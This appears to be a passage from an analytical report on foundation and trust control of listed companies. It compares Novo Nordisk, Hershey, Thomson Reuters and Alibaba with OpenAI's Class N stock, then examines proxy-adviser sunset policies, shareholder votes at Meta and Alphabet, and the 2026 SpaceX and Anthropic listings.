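The Norwegian fund gave no reason for abstaining, but it does not seem to oppose foundation control in principle. At an earlier annual meeting, it opposed another shareholder's proposal that Novo Nordisk start planning for a change of ownership, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Novo Nordisk A/S*, an undated record of its voting intentions. The fund may have accepted the foundation's majority on the understanding that the foundation would rarely use it this way.

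After the November meeting, only two of the five directors elected by shareholders were independent, fewer than the Danish governance code recommends. Danish companies may depart from the code if they explain why, and Novo Nordisk promised in its *Corporate Governance Report 2025* to fix the shortfall in March. Shareholders then elected three more directors, and five of the eight are now independent. In October the foundation had planned to add only two in March, so the third may have been a small concession.

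Sørensen still chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, but intends to lead the company's board for only two to three years. He told investors that the foundation did not want to keep such a close hold on the company permanently, according to BioSpace. Majken Schultz, who chairs the foundation that controls the Danish brewer Carlsberg, said the dispute had confirmed that her foundation should go in the opposite direction (Kongskov, 2026, *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*). She wants Carlsberg's board to understand the foundation's "red lines" in advance.

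OpenAI's company and foundation boards already share a chair, which is the arrangement that upset Novo's investors. The overlap at OpenAI is greater, because all the company's directors also sit on the foundation's board. New shareholders would at least know this when they bought, whereas Novo's investors had bought into a company with a separate chair.

### Hershey

Milton Hershey set up the trust that controls Hershey to fund a school for children from poor families. Under a 1909 deed, the trust's duty is to the school, not to Hershey's shareholders, according to Fortune (2016). In 2002 the trust owned 31% of the common shares but held 77% of the votes (Convenience Store News' *Hershey Trust Halts Sale*), because most of its stock belonged to a class with ten votes a share.

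As at Novo Nordisk, the other shareholders could not outvote this majority. But the trust could sell its stake, and in July 2002 it announced that it was looking for a buyer. Just Food reported that more than half of the trust's $5.4 billion endowment was in Hershey stock. The trust argued that it had a legal duty to spread its investments.

Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who oversaw the trust because it was a charity, had proposed a year earlier that it diversify, according to Chief Marketer. The decision to sell apparently followed a meeting with Fisher's representatives (PRovoke Media).

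The plan caused an outcry among the school's former pupils and residents of the town of Hershey, where the company employed about 6,200 people. Fisher, who was running for governor, also opposed it. He asked the county court that supervises charitable trusts to stop the sale, arguing that the sale needed the court's approval and would cause the town "irreparable harm". In early September, about six weeks after the trust's announcement, Judge Warren Morgan issued a temporary injunction until the court had considered the sale's economic and social effects, according to Education Week (2002).

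By then the chewing gum maker Wrigley had bid about $12 billion for Hershey, and Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes had jointly offered about $10.2 billion (Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*). The trust nevertheless dropped the sale on 17 September. Hershey's shares fell 13% to $64.16.

Ordinary shareholders and the trust therefore both had a strong reason to want the trust to give up control, but a public official kept the arrangement in place against their wishes. Fisher then asked the court to make the trust sign a binding promise not to sell. The trust instead offered to seek court approval for any future sale. Judge Morgan ended the injunction because there was no longer a sale to stop, but ordered the trust to give the attorney general prompt written notice if it ever planned another.

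That order resembles the OpenAI Foundation's duty to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to weaken its right to appoint directors. Neither gives the attorney general a veto, though Fisher's success suggests that an attorney general who can go to court quickly may not need one. But a sale takes months, which gave Fisher time to build a case, while the OpenAI Foundation's board could give up its Class N stock in a single resolution. Fisher's change of mind also suggests that this kind of protection depends on who holds the office and what voters want at the time.

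The Hershey trust's financial reason for selling applies much less to the OpenAI Foundation. The trust could not sell all its stock without losing its votes. The foundation also has most of its wealth in one company, but its power does not depend on its ordinary shares, so it can diversify without giving up control.

Hershey's trust did not diversify much. In 2016 it still owned close to a third of the company, and Hershey shares made up more than two-thirds of its investments (Fortune 2016). It had stopped a possible deal with Cadbury in 2007 and prevented Hershey from bidding for Cadbury in 2010.

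In 2016 the snack maker Mondelez tried to buy Hershey, which was controlled by a trust. Four of the trust's board members had resigned in under a year, and it was in a bitter dispute with the attorney general's office over its governance, according to Fortune (2016). Joel Glenn Brenner, who wrote a history of the chocolate industry, thought this might weaken the trust's resistance to a sale. Mondelez gave up that August, and the trust still controls Hershey.

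### Reuters

The trustees who protect Reuters do not choose its board. They hold a single Founders Share, which lets them block certain changes.

Reuters's Trust Principles commit it to integrity, independence and freedom from bias. British newspapers and press associations owned the agency until 1984, when it listed in London and on Nasdaq. To protect the principles from future shareholders, Reuters created a new company to hold the Founders Share, according to Thomson Reuters. No ordinary shareholder could own 15% or more of Reuters, and if someone tried to take control, the Founders Share could outvote all other shares combined.

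The newspapers that had owned Reuters also kept shares with four votes each, while the public's had one. British institutional investors objected to this when Reuters listed. Reuters later proposed to turn the four-vote shares into ordinary ones and keep the Founders Share (WatersTechnology's *Reuters Proposes One Class Of Common Stock*). Investors had less reason to oppose the Founders Share, because it brought its holder no profit and mattered only in unusual circumstances, whereas the newspapers' extra votes applied to every decision and favoured one group of investors over another.

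In 2007 the Canadian company Thomson agreed to buy Reuters. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's investment company, would own more than half of the combined business, far above the 15% limit. The trustees could have refused, but one of them later told The Baron, a website for former Reuters staff, that they had accepted because they got a new Founders Share, similar to the old one, and a guarantee that the principles would cover the whole business, with about 60,000 employees.

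Woodbridge also made commitments of its own, which Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company describes in a brochure:

- It would use its votes to support the principles.
- It would not transfer its majority to anyone who had not agreed to support them, unless the trustees consented.
- If it sold enough stock to bring its holding down to 35% or less, the Founders Share would regain its previous rights.

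The trustees therefore gave up their strongest power for as long as Woodbridge remains a large shareholder, in return for a promise about the company's conduct. The Founders Share still carries extra votes if someone else tries to build up a large stake. But the trustees cannot appoint or remove directors, while Woodbridge can because it holds a majority of the votes. If the board neglected the principles in an ordinary business decision, the trustees would have to rely on persuasion or on enforcing their agreements.

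In 2009, Thomson Reuters replaced its two linked parent companies with one and gave up its London listing. The Founders Share Company supported this too, according to The Baron (2009). The trustees thus agreed to both of the largest changes since 1984, and investors have had little to dispute.

The Thomson Reuters founders share remains in force, and shareholders have no say in who controls it. Its holder must have 14 to 18 trustees, whom the holder's board appoints on the advice of a nomination committee (Thomson Reuters' *The Trustees*). In January 2026 Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2026) announced that the board had chosen Stephen Toope as its new chair.

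The OpenAI Foundation also has blocking rights, including one over a sale of the company. Like the Reuters trustees, it could use them to bargain for commitments from a buyer. It can also replace directors, which the Reuters trustees cannot do.

### Alibaba

The Alibaba Partnership consists mainly of senior managers of Alibaba and related companies, and the existing partners elect new ones. Alibaba's articles of association give the partnership the exclusive right to nominate up to a simple majority of the directors (Alibaba Group). The partnership holds this right regardless of how many shares its members own. Adding board seats does not weaken the right, since the partnership could nominate six of eleven directors instead of five of nine.

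Shareholders still vote on each nominee, who needs a majority of the votes cast. If they reject one, the partnership can appoint someone else, who serves until the next annual meeting. Shareholders can therefore block a nominee but cannot fill the seat themselves. OpenAI's shareholders will be in a similar position if they remove a director, because the Foundation chooses the replacement.

Shareholders can remove the partnership's right only with 95% of the votes at a meeting. Anyone with slightly more than 5% of those votes can block its removal, and the founders and partners probably own enough stock to do so. OpenAI's outside shareholders have even less power, since they cannot remove the Class N rights without the Foundation's consent, even by a unanimous vote.

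Alibaba first wanted to list in Hong Kong, but the exchange there required equal voting rights and feared that Alibaba's partnership would let managers with a small stake control most of the board. In 2013 the exchange refused to make an exception. Alibaba kept the partnership and listed on the NYSE in September 2014, raising $25 billion in what was then the world's largest initial public offering.

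SoftBank, Yahoo and Alibaba's founders Jack Ma and Joe Tsai had already agreed to vote for the partnership's nominees, and SoftBank got the right to nominate a director. Alibaba Group described a similar agreement in its 2019 listing document for Hong Kong, by which time Altaba had succeeded Yahoo as a shareholder. At the New York listing, the four together held more than half of the shares, so the nominees were almost certain to be elected. SoftBank has since sold most of its stake, which leaves the nominees more dependent on other shareholders.

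In April 2018, Hong Kong began to admit some companies with unequal votes. It also let Chinese companies already listed in New York or London keep their existing structures if they took a second listing in Hong Kong. Alibaba did so in November 2019, with the partnership's rights intact. Hong Kong had held to its principle for about five years and lost a record listing as a result. It then abandoned the principle, as the NYSE had in the 1980s.

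The NYSE's decision to list Alibaba is encouraging for OpenAI, which can also choose between exchanges and would bring a very large listing to either. But it is only a partial precedent, because Alibaba is a foreign company and the NYSE lets foreign companies follow their home countries' governance practices in many respects. Alibaba's partnership, like Anthropic's trust, also chooses only a majority of the board, whereas the OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI's entire board.

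### How the four compare with OpenAI

| | Novo Nordisk | Hershey | Thomson Reuters | Alibaba | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the right | A foundation | A school's trust | Trustees | A partnership of managers | A foundation |
| Holder's stake | 28% | 31% in 2002 | One special share | None required | 26% in October 2025, but none required |
| Source of its power | 77% of the votes | 77% of the votes in 2002 | Founders Share and an agreement with Woodbridge | Articles of association | Class N stock |
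| Power over the board | Elects all directors except the employees' | Elects most directors | None | Nominates a majority | Appoints all directors |
| Who could end it | The foundation, but only if its own articles change | The trust, after notice to the attorney general | The trustees, by consenting | 95% of the votes at a meeting | The Foundation's board |
| Sharpest conflict | Replacement of the board, 2025 | Attempted sale, 2002 | Thomson takeover, 2007–08 | Hong Kong's refusal, 2013 | Not yet listed |
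| Outcome | The foundation won | The attorney general stopped the sale | The trustees agreed, on conditions | Alibaba listed in New York | – |

Novo's foundation and Hershey's trust control their companies by holding most of the votes. They can decide ordinary resolutions as well as board elections, so a campaign by other investors has almost no chance of beating them at a meeting. Each also owns more than a quarter of its company, so a bad decision costs it a great deal of money. That exposure reassures other shareholders somewhat, but it also gives the foundation or trust a reason to sell, as Hershey's trust tried to do.

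The Reuters trustees have no such financial reason to give up their share. They cannot initiate decisions, so their power matters only when someone else needs their consent, and they used it to obtain promises. Investors can accept a right like this fairly easily because it leaves most decisions to people whom shareholders elect.

Alibaba's partnership can shape the board without holding a majority of the votes, so its influence depends on the wording of the company's articles. It can be outvoted on ordinary resolutions, and its members may bear little of the loss if its nominees do badly. Investors have more reason to object to this kind of right to nominate directors than to a veto that trustees rarely use. Once the company has listed, they have little chance of removing the nomination right unless its holder agrees.

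OpenAI's Class N stock combines the power to appoint directors with several blocking rights. The Foundation's stake gives it a financial interest similar to that of Novo Nordisk's foundation, but only while it chooses to keep the shares. Outside shareholders would find the Class N rights at least as hard to remove as any of the four. The main weakness is that the Foundation's own board could give up control, which it has more freedom to do than the board of Novo Nordisk's foundation.

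These histories probably make special rights look more durable than they are. All four companies were successful enough to list with their rights in place and then to stay well known. A company that drops such a right before listing usually does so in private talks with its banks and early investors, and its prospectus describes only the rights that remain. Other companies may have stayed private because they could not find investors on those terms. Nobody knows how many companies of either kind there are, so the survival of all four rights cannot be used to estimate how often such rights last.

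Even among companies whose history is public, some special rights have ended or failed to work as intended. KKR agreed to end its special control share while it was a listed company. Ben & Jerry's independent board lost much of its practical power after the ice cream maker became part of a larger group.

Unusually, much of OpenAI's pre-listing charter is already public through the California attorney general's memorandum. If the company weakens the Class N rights before it lists, anyone will be able to see the change by comparing the memorandum with the charter in the prospectus.

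## What institutional investors and governance advisers demand, and what their votes achieve

When OpenAI publishes its prospectus, many institutional investors will check whether the Foundation's power over the board has an end date. The main American association of such investors accepts unequal votes in a newly listed company only if they expire within a set period, preferably seven years. The governance advisers ISS and Glass Lewis also use a seven-year limit. OpenAI's Class N stock has no end date. The advisers usually recommend voting against the directors in such cases, but OpenAI's public shareholders would have no vote in board elections.

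### The seven-year limit

The Council of Institutional Investors calls one share, one vote "a bedrock principle of good corporate governance". It wants companies to list with equal voting rights or commit to adopting them over "a reasonably limited period", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Voting on Voting Rights* (2025). The International Corporate Governance Network also discourages dual-class shares.

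The Council of Institutional Investors has tried to make a seven-year limit on unequal voting rights compulsory. Its *Petition to NYSE on Multiclass Sunset Provisions* (Bertsch, Borrus and colleagues, 2018) asked the exchange to list new multi-class companies only if their charters converted all shares to one share, one vote within seven years. Nasdaq received a similar petition. The Council's *Letter to Delaware State Bar Association* (2019) proposed the same limit for Delaware law, with extensions if shareholders approved them by majority vote. The exchanges and Delaware still allow unequal votes with no end date.

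Both proposals covered common stock with unequal votes. They would probably have applied to OpenAI's Class N stock, which seems to be a kind of common stock, but not to a preferred share that elects the board. Under the Council's broader general principle, investors should vote "in proportion to the size of their holdings", but OpenAI's ordinary shareholders own almost all of the company and have no vote on who joins its board.

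A sunset clause can also depend on an event. In comments to ISS, the staff of the Council of Institutional Investors dismissed clauses that end unequal votes only when the favoured class falls below 5% of total voting power. They wrote that such clauses let a company "tick the box" without meaning anything. They described another kind of clause as more moderate. It takes effect once the founder holds less than 25% of the common stock. The OpenAI Foundation's stake has probably already fallen below that level, so such a clause might have ended its control.

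### Why seven years

The argument for a time limit relies on studies of how the stock market values dual-class companies as they age. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones from their listing onwards, and found that the dual-class companies on average began with a higher valuation and lost that advantage within six to nine years. Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely also found that the advantage turned into a discount as companies matured. The older dual-class companies in their study had fallen behind on profit margins, innovation and labour productivity.

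Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, presented figures on 157 dual-class listings in a 2018 speech. Seven or more years after listing, companies whose insiders had permanent control traded at a significant discount to those with a sunset clause.

The usual explanation is that a founder's judgement is worth most when a company is young. Later, the founder may sell shares and so lose less from bad decisions, while keeping most of the votes.

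These comparisons are observational. Founders who agree to a sunset may be more careful with shareholders' money in other ways, which could account for some of Jackson's discount. Companies that drop their unequal votes early leave the dual-class group, and they may differ from those that stay.

Critics of time-based sunsets argue that any fixed date is arbitrary, since companies mature at different speeds. A controller may also have reason to sell the company or extract value from it before the date arrives. These critics tend to prefer clauses tied to an event, such as the founder's departure or a fall in the founder's stake.

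The studies are mostly about founders and their families, so they are weak evidence about control by a nonprofit. A foundation doesn't retire or leave its votes to less capable children. But it can sell its shares and keep its power, as OpenAI's Foundation is free to do. The concern about a controller with little money at stake then applies in full.

A seven-year sunset can suit a founder's business plan, but it has no obvious connection to the OpenAI Foundation's mission. If OpenAI listed in 2027 with such a sunset, the Foundation would lose its power over the board in 2034, whether or not the risks it is meant to guard against had shrunk.

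### What ISS and Glass Lewis would recommend

ISS generally recommends voting against directors of companies with unequal votes. It may oppose individual directors, a committee or the whole board, and it considers new nominees case by case. ISS's *Proxy Voting Guidelines Benchmark Policy Changes for 2026* (2025) defines unequal votes to include classes of shares "not entitled to vote on all the same ballot items or nominees", so the definition covers special appointment rights as well as extra votes.

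Since February 2026, the definition has covered preferred stock as well as common stock, so a company cannot avoid the policy by calling its shares preferred. ISS still accepts preferred shares that vote only on matters affecting their own class. Some of the Foundation's consent rights, such as its veto over harmful changes to Class N, are similar to the votes this exception allows, but the exception would not cover the power to choose the whole board. Weil's *ISS Policies Affecting Director Elections* (2026) lists the same basic policy as of August.

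OpenAI could satisfy ISS by adopting a seven-year sunset or by giving minority shareholders a regular binding vote on whether to keep the structure. Under either option, the Foundation could lose its power without consenting at the time.

OpenAI's lawyers might try another ISS exception, for super-voting shares with less than 5% of total voting power. Whether it applies depends on which votes are counted, as with FTSE Russell's voting-rights hurdle, but ISS would find it harder to ignore board elections because its own definition mentions nominees.

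Glass Lewis's 2026 guidelines for American companies (in a copy hosted by the insurer Ameritas) are harsher on newly listed companies. If a company goes public with voting rights that are not proportional to shareholders' economic interests, Glass Lewis generally recommends voting against every director who served at the time. The board can avoid this by adopting a sunset clause that ends the unequal voting rights within seven years, or by promising a shareholder vote on the structure at the first meeting after the listing. At older multi-class companies without such a sunset clause, Glass Lewis recommends voting against the chair of the governance committee.

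These rules do not mention special appointment rights, but OpenAI would probably still break them because its ordinary shareholders would hold most of the economic interest but could not vote for directors. Glass Lewis also considers whether shareholders of a newly listed company can remove directors without cause. OpenAI would do better on that point, though the two-thirds threshold and the yearly limit make the right hard to use.

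Glass Lewis defines a controlled company as one where a holder or group owns more than half of the voting shares. It does not require such a company to have a board that is two-thirds independent, because it reasons that the controller's interests are "the interests of the majority of shareholders". This reasoning fits a founder with most of the votes on everything better than it fits the Foundation, which can lose an ordinary resolution.

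If Glass Lewis instead treated the Foundation as a holder of 20% to 50% of the votes, it would accept representatives of the Foundation only in proportion to its stake, in about two of the nine board seats rather than all nine.

Under either treatment, Glass Lewis opposes any audit committee member affiliated with a controlling shareholder. It might therefore object to all of OpenAI's outside directors because of their Foundation seats, even though SEC rules would let them serve.

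### What outside shareholders want at Meta and Alphabet

Each year, shareholders of Meta and Alphabet vote on a proposal to give every share one vote. The proposals are requests, so a board could refuse one even if it passed. None has ever come close to passing, because the companies' founders hold most of the votes.

Mark Zuckerberg owns only about 14% of Meta, according to Minette (2026) of the Catholic investor Mercy Investment Services. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control 52.7% of its votes, mostly through shares with ten votes each. Nearly half of Alphabet's shares have no vote.

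The official results therefore say little about what other shareholders want. Their support can be estimated by assuming that the founders voted against the proposal and taking their votes out:

*outside support = votes for ÷ (votes for + votes against − founders' votes)*

The Meta vote counts come from the company's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). *Meta AGM Results*, from the governance newsletter corpgov, put Zuckerberg's votes at 3.42 billion. The Alphabet figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells data from SEC filings.

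| Equal-voting proposal, 2026 | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for | 1.31 billion | 3.85 billion |
| Votes against | 3.65 billion | 8.50 billion |
| Official support | 26.5% | 31.1% |
| Founders' votes | 3.42 billion | 7.47 billion |
| Support without the founders' votes | 85% | 79% |
| Support without any ten-vote shares | 85% | 96% |

The last two rows barely differ at Meta because Zuckerberg holds almost all the ten-vote shares represented at the meeting. At Alphabet, other people hold ten-vote shares worth about 6% of all votes, and the company does not disclose how they voted. The 96% estimate assumes they all voted against the proposal, while the 79% estimate counts them as outsiders, so outside support was probably between the two. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) also concluded that most independent shareholders at both companies wanted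 equal votes.

Official support was close to its ceiling. If every Meta shareholder except Zuckerberg had voted for the proposal, it would have received 31%.

Support has been stable for years. At Alphabet, the official figure was 30.7% in 2023, based on the counts in *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023). It was 31.3% in 2024, according to Alphabet, and 30.6% in 2025, according to figures reproduced by Equibles. At Meta, the proposal's sponsors put support among outside shareholders at 84% for 2024 in an entry on PRI, a network of investors that collects such proposals, and at 88% for 2025 in a later PRI entry, *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

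Neither company has given up its unequal voting rights. Alphabet's board says the structure provides strategic flexibility, and it rejected even a proposal that allowed seven years for the change.

Alphabet's outside shareholders overwhelmingly supported equal voting rights even though the company's net income rose 32% in 2025, to $132 billion. Many investors apparently object to unequal votes on principle, so OpenAI could not count on good results to gain their support. But the same investors kept their Alphabet shares, which suggests that many will tolerate a structure they vote against every year.

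The very large asset managers favour equal votes in principle and probably contributed to these results, because support of 80% or more from outside shareholders would be hard to reach if BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street all voted no. Among pension funds, CalSTRS has been especially vocal in opposing dual-class shares, according to CIO.

### Protest votes against directors

Investors who cannot change a company's structure can vote against the directors who maintain it. At Meta in 2026, most outside shareholders opposed the director John Elkann, who chairs the carmaker Stellantis. He kept his seat with 82.7% of the vote, but would have received only 44.6% without Mark Zuckerberg's votes.

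The protest was probably more about attendance than control. Elkann attended at least 70% of his board and committee meetings in 2025, but less than the 75% that investors commonly expect. Dana White, who had the same attendance problem, got 72.5% of the outside vote.

Unequal voting rights may have contributed more to the opposition to Peggy Alford. She chairs the Meta committee responsible for governance, which makes her the natural target of Glass Lewis's policy, and she received 56.3% of the outside vote. John Hennessy, who chairs the equivalent committee at Alphabet, received between 54% and 62%, depending on whether the count excludes all the ten-vote shares or only the founders' votes. Several other directors at both companies received more than 95%.

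Outside shareholders seem to express their objection by opposing one or two directors, and both companies can ignore it. Even if every other Meta shareholder had withheld their votes from a nominee, Zuckerberg's votes alone would have given that nominee 69% of the vote.

Glass Lewis still expects a board to talk to unaffiliated shareholders when at least 20% of them vote against management, and to respond more fully when a majority do. At multi-class companies, it counts these shareholders' votes as if each share carried one vote. The equal-voting proposals easily passed that test at both companies, but the boards kept their multi-class structures.

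Alphabet's shareholders re-elected the same ten directors in 2026 as in 2025. Opposition to Page fell from 19.1% to 2.1% of the official vote, although his control had not changed. Votes against directors are therefore a poor measure of what shareholders think about control.

Boards may make concessions on smaller matters. In October 2025 Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee, which did not reduce the founders' control. The company later cited the committee when opposing a proposal for closer board oversight of AI.

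### The advisers are losing their standard recommendations

On 14 October 2025 Glass Lewis announced it would stop issuing standard voting recommendations in 2027. Clients will instead choose among views oriented towards management, governance, activism or sustainability, according to The Irish Times' *Glass Lewis to end benchmark voting recommendations on proxy issues* (2025). The firm said one perspective was "no longer sufficient".

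Republican politicians had attacked Glass Lewis and ISS for favouring diversity and environmental policies. Mayer Brown's *Glass Lewis Announces End to Benchmark Recommendations* (2025) reports that Glass Lewis pointed to the growing split between American and European investors when explaining its decision to end benchmark recommendations, and that a spokesperson indirectly linked the decision to the politicians' criticism. ISS had recently launched a research service without voting recommendations, according to Governance Intelligence's *Glass Lewis to ditch 'benchmark' or 'house' policies from 2027* (2025).

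In 2025 Texas passed a law requiring advisers to warn clients when their advice is not based solely on shareholders' financial interests, and both firms challenged it in court. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to scrutinise the advisers and reconsider the rules on their work. A month later JPMorgan's asset management business said it would stop using outside advisers for its American votes.

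Some managers, including BlackRock and Vanguard, also let some fund investors choose a voting policy, and participation by Vanguard's retail investors more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, according to *Glass Lewis to Replace Benchmark Guidelines With Tailored Proxy Voting Policies in 2027* (2025) by the law firm Cooley. The firm expects a single adviser's policy to cause fewer waves of opposition. Breheny, Fox and colleagues warn companies in *Glass Lewis To End Benchmark Proxy Voting Policy* (2025) that close votes will become harder to predict.

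If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, it will probably hold its first annual meeting as a public company after Glass Lewis has abandoned its standard policy. That would help OpenAI, because only clients who choose the governance view may still receive the recommendation to oppose every director who took the company public.

But investors' own opinions on equal votes have not obviously changed. Outside support for equal votes at Meta and Alphabet was about as high in 2026 as before the political attacks began. The attacks have concentrated on environmental and social questions, where investors disagree much more. Both advisers still had a standard policy in 2026, however, so that year's votes do not show what clients will do without one.

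The SEC has made it easier for companies to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. On request, its staff used to review a company's reasons for leaving out a proposal and say whether they agreed. In November 2025 the agency said it would stop doing this for most requests during the 2026 proxy season.

Amazon's experience shows the possible effect of giving companies more freedom to exclude shareholder proposals. In 2025 it tried to exclude twelve. SEC staff agreed with it on five, the sponsors withdrew three and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. Companies do not always use the extra freedom, however. In 2026 Meta did not try to exclude any proposals and Alphabet gave notice of only one. Glass Lewis' *2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* for shareholder proposals generally support ending multi-class shares, but that support has no effect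 on the vote if a proposal is kept off the ballot.

### What OpenAI's shareholders could vote on

An equal-voting proposal would have a much better chance at OpenAI than at Meta or Alphabet, because the Foundation's Class N stock would probably not help the Foundation in a vote on an ordinary resolution. Microsoft's votes could decide whether the proposal passed.

Suppose the other shareholders support a proposal to let them elect directors as strongly as Meta's outside shareholders supported equal votes, at 85%. With the October 2025 stakes, one vote per share and full turnout, the results would be:

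| Who votes against as a block | Their combined stake | Total support for the proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Foundation alone | 26% | 63% | Passes |
| The Foundation and Microsoft | 53% | 40% | Fails |

A listing would reduce both stakes and make the proposal easier to pass. OpenAI could then face an official majority against its system of control, which has never happened at Meta or Alphabet. That would embarrass the company and give critics a simple fact to cite.

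A successful shareholder proposal would not oblige OpenAI's board to act, and the OpenAI Foundation could still veto the charter amendment needed to carry it out. When a board ignores a successful proposal on shareholder rights, Glass Lewis normally recommends voting against the members of its governance committee, but at OpenAI only the Foundation could cast those votes.

Shareholders could try to remove directors instead, but with the Foundation opposed, that would probably take more than 80% of the remaining shares. Past protests have fallen well short of that level. At Meta, only about 55% of the outside votes cast went against Elkann.

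Voting against new share-based pay plans would be more effective, because that vote is binding. If the Foundation supported a plan with a 26% stake and all shares were voted, opponents would need about 68% of the other shares to defeat it. At Alphabet's 2026 meeting, between 24% and 30% of outside votes did not support an increase in shares for employees. Investors seem reluctant to block such plans, perhaps because doing so could drive away the staff their investment depends on.

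Institutional investors are more willing to oppose executives' pay, but this vote is only advisory. At Alphabet, outside support for the pay programme was 41% if all ten-vote shares are excluded and 51% if only the founders' votes are excluded, so it is unclear whether most outside shareholders supported it.

Investors who want to end the Foundation's control would have to rely mainly on means other than voting. They could, for example, insist on a lower price at the listing. If OpenAI sold $60 billion of stock, as FTSE Russell assumed in February, each 1% off the price would cost the company $600 million and reduce the value of the Foundation's stake by about $2 billion. OpenAI and the Foundation therefore both have reason to avoid a discount, although 1% would be little to pay for keeping control.

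Active investors could refuse to buy, but a refusal by a few pension funds would probably matter little if other buyers were eager.

Lawsuits could stop directors from breaching their duties or the charter, but the Foundation's right to choose the board is part of the charter. A company can also restrict shareholders' lawsuits through its bylaws. Glass Lewis may recommend votes against governance committee members who do this, according to Paul, Weiss' *Glass Lewis Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*, but OpenAI's shareholders do not have that vote.

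Regulators may not be much help to investors either. The SEC has little power over voting rights. The attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on nonprofit control in 2025, so investors would be asking them to reverse their position.

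## The SpaceX and Anthropic listings of 2026

Investors' objections to a company's structure carry the most weight at its first share sale, but neither SpaceX nor Anthropic had trouble finding buyers for its very large listing in 2026. SpaceX listed in June with the usual arrangement of extra votes for its founder, Elon Musk. The AI company Anthropic listed in November with a body of trustees entitled to elect most of its board.

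### SpaceX

Musk controls SpaceX through shares with extra votes, which make it a controlled company under the exchanges' rules. SpaceX sold $75 billion of stock at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The sale raised three times as much as Alibaba's record listing of 2014. The total could rise to $86.25 billion if the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, used their option to buy more.

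The sale is only a loose guide to OpenAI's prospects. Musk's shares carry votes on every question, unlike the Foundation's Class N stock, and investors have been familiar with this kind of control for decades through companies such as Meta.

SpaceX was also the first of the three expected giant listings under the index providers' new rules. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this would help Anthropic and OpenAI, because investors would already have seen the rules applied. S&P kept its 12-month waiting period, so SpaceX cannot join the S&P 500 before June 2027.

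### Anthropic's five classes of share

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic calls its structure "novel". The company has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | One a share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
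| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes, the same as Class A |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Anthropic's Class N stock is an ordinary investment without voting rights, and it generally converts into Class A when a partner sells it to an unrelated buyer. It has no connection to OpenAI's stock of the same name.

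The "general vote" covers most shareholder decisions, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Unlike the power of ten-vote shares, the founders' percentage of this vote is fixed, so they would still have 50.1% if Anthropic doubled its Class A shares. The company warns buyers in the filing that they generally cannot affect any result "regardless of how they vote".

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, and that the new arrangement was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Anthropic already had a trust that could choose most of its directors, so the extra votes added a second layer of protection just before listing.

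Each founder also owns about 240 million shares of Class A stock, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the listing price, the seven stakes together are worth about $139 billion, or 9% of the company. But each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away as much as 98% of their stock and still have a say over the Class F share. Supporters of sunset clauses worry most about this situation, in which a controller has a majority of the votes and very little money at stake.

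The founders can use their voting majority only if at least four of the seven agree on how to cast the Class F votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If fewer than four agree, the Class F votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders would in effect decide.

The Class F share expires once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. This could take decades, and it would not satisfy the Council of Institutional Investors or the governance advisers, who want a limit of seven years. If only three founders were left in the group, two of them could presumably direct a majority of the votes. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

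The founders' share at Anthropic prevents a resolution for equal votes from passing against the founders' wishes, while the OpenAI Foundation could lose a vote on such a resolution despite its special stock. OpenAI could protect the Foundation in the same way by giving it a majority of the general vote. It would probably have to do so before listing, because the exchanges' voting-rights policy would make this difficult afterwards.

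### Three trust directors or four

The final prospectus gives the trust four of seven seats, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Some accounts give three, probably because one of the four was vacant. In October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan as the trust's directors, along with a fourth seat that had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

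That vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter of the time, the chief executive, co-founder Dario Amodei, normally broke ties. So for about five months the trust was entitled to a board majority but lacked one, only because it had not made an appointment.

One of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. Without that approval, the trust would be sure of only three seats, one short of a majority.

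The listing changed who fills the other three.

| Who elects the directors | Seats before the listing | Seats after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 | 4 |
| Common shareholders | 2 | 3, with the founders holding 50.1% of the vote |
| Investors with preferred stock | 1 | 0 |

Private investors had chosen one director, Yasmin Razavi, but the new charter gives them no seat of their own. The founders can outvote everyone else on the three seats that the trust does not fill. If outside investors used their leverage at the listing to demand more influence over the board, they did not get it.

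### The trustees

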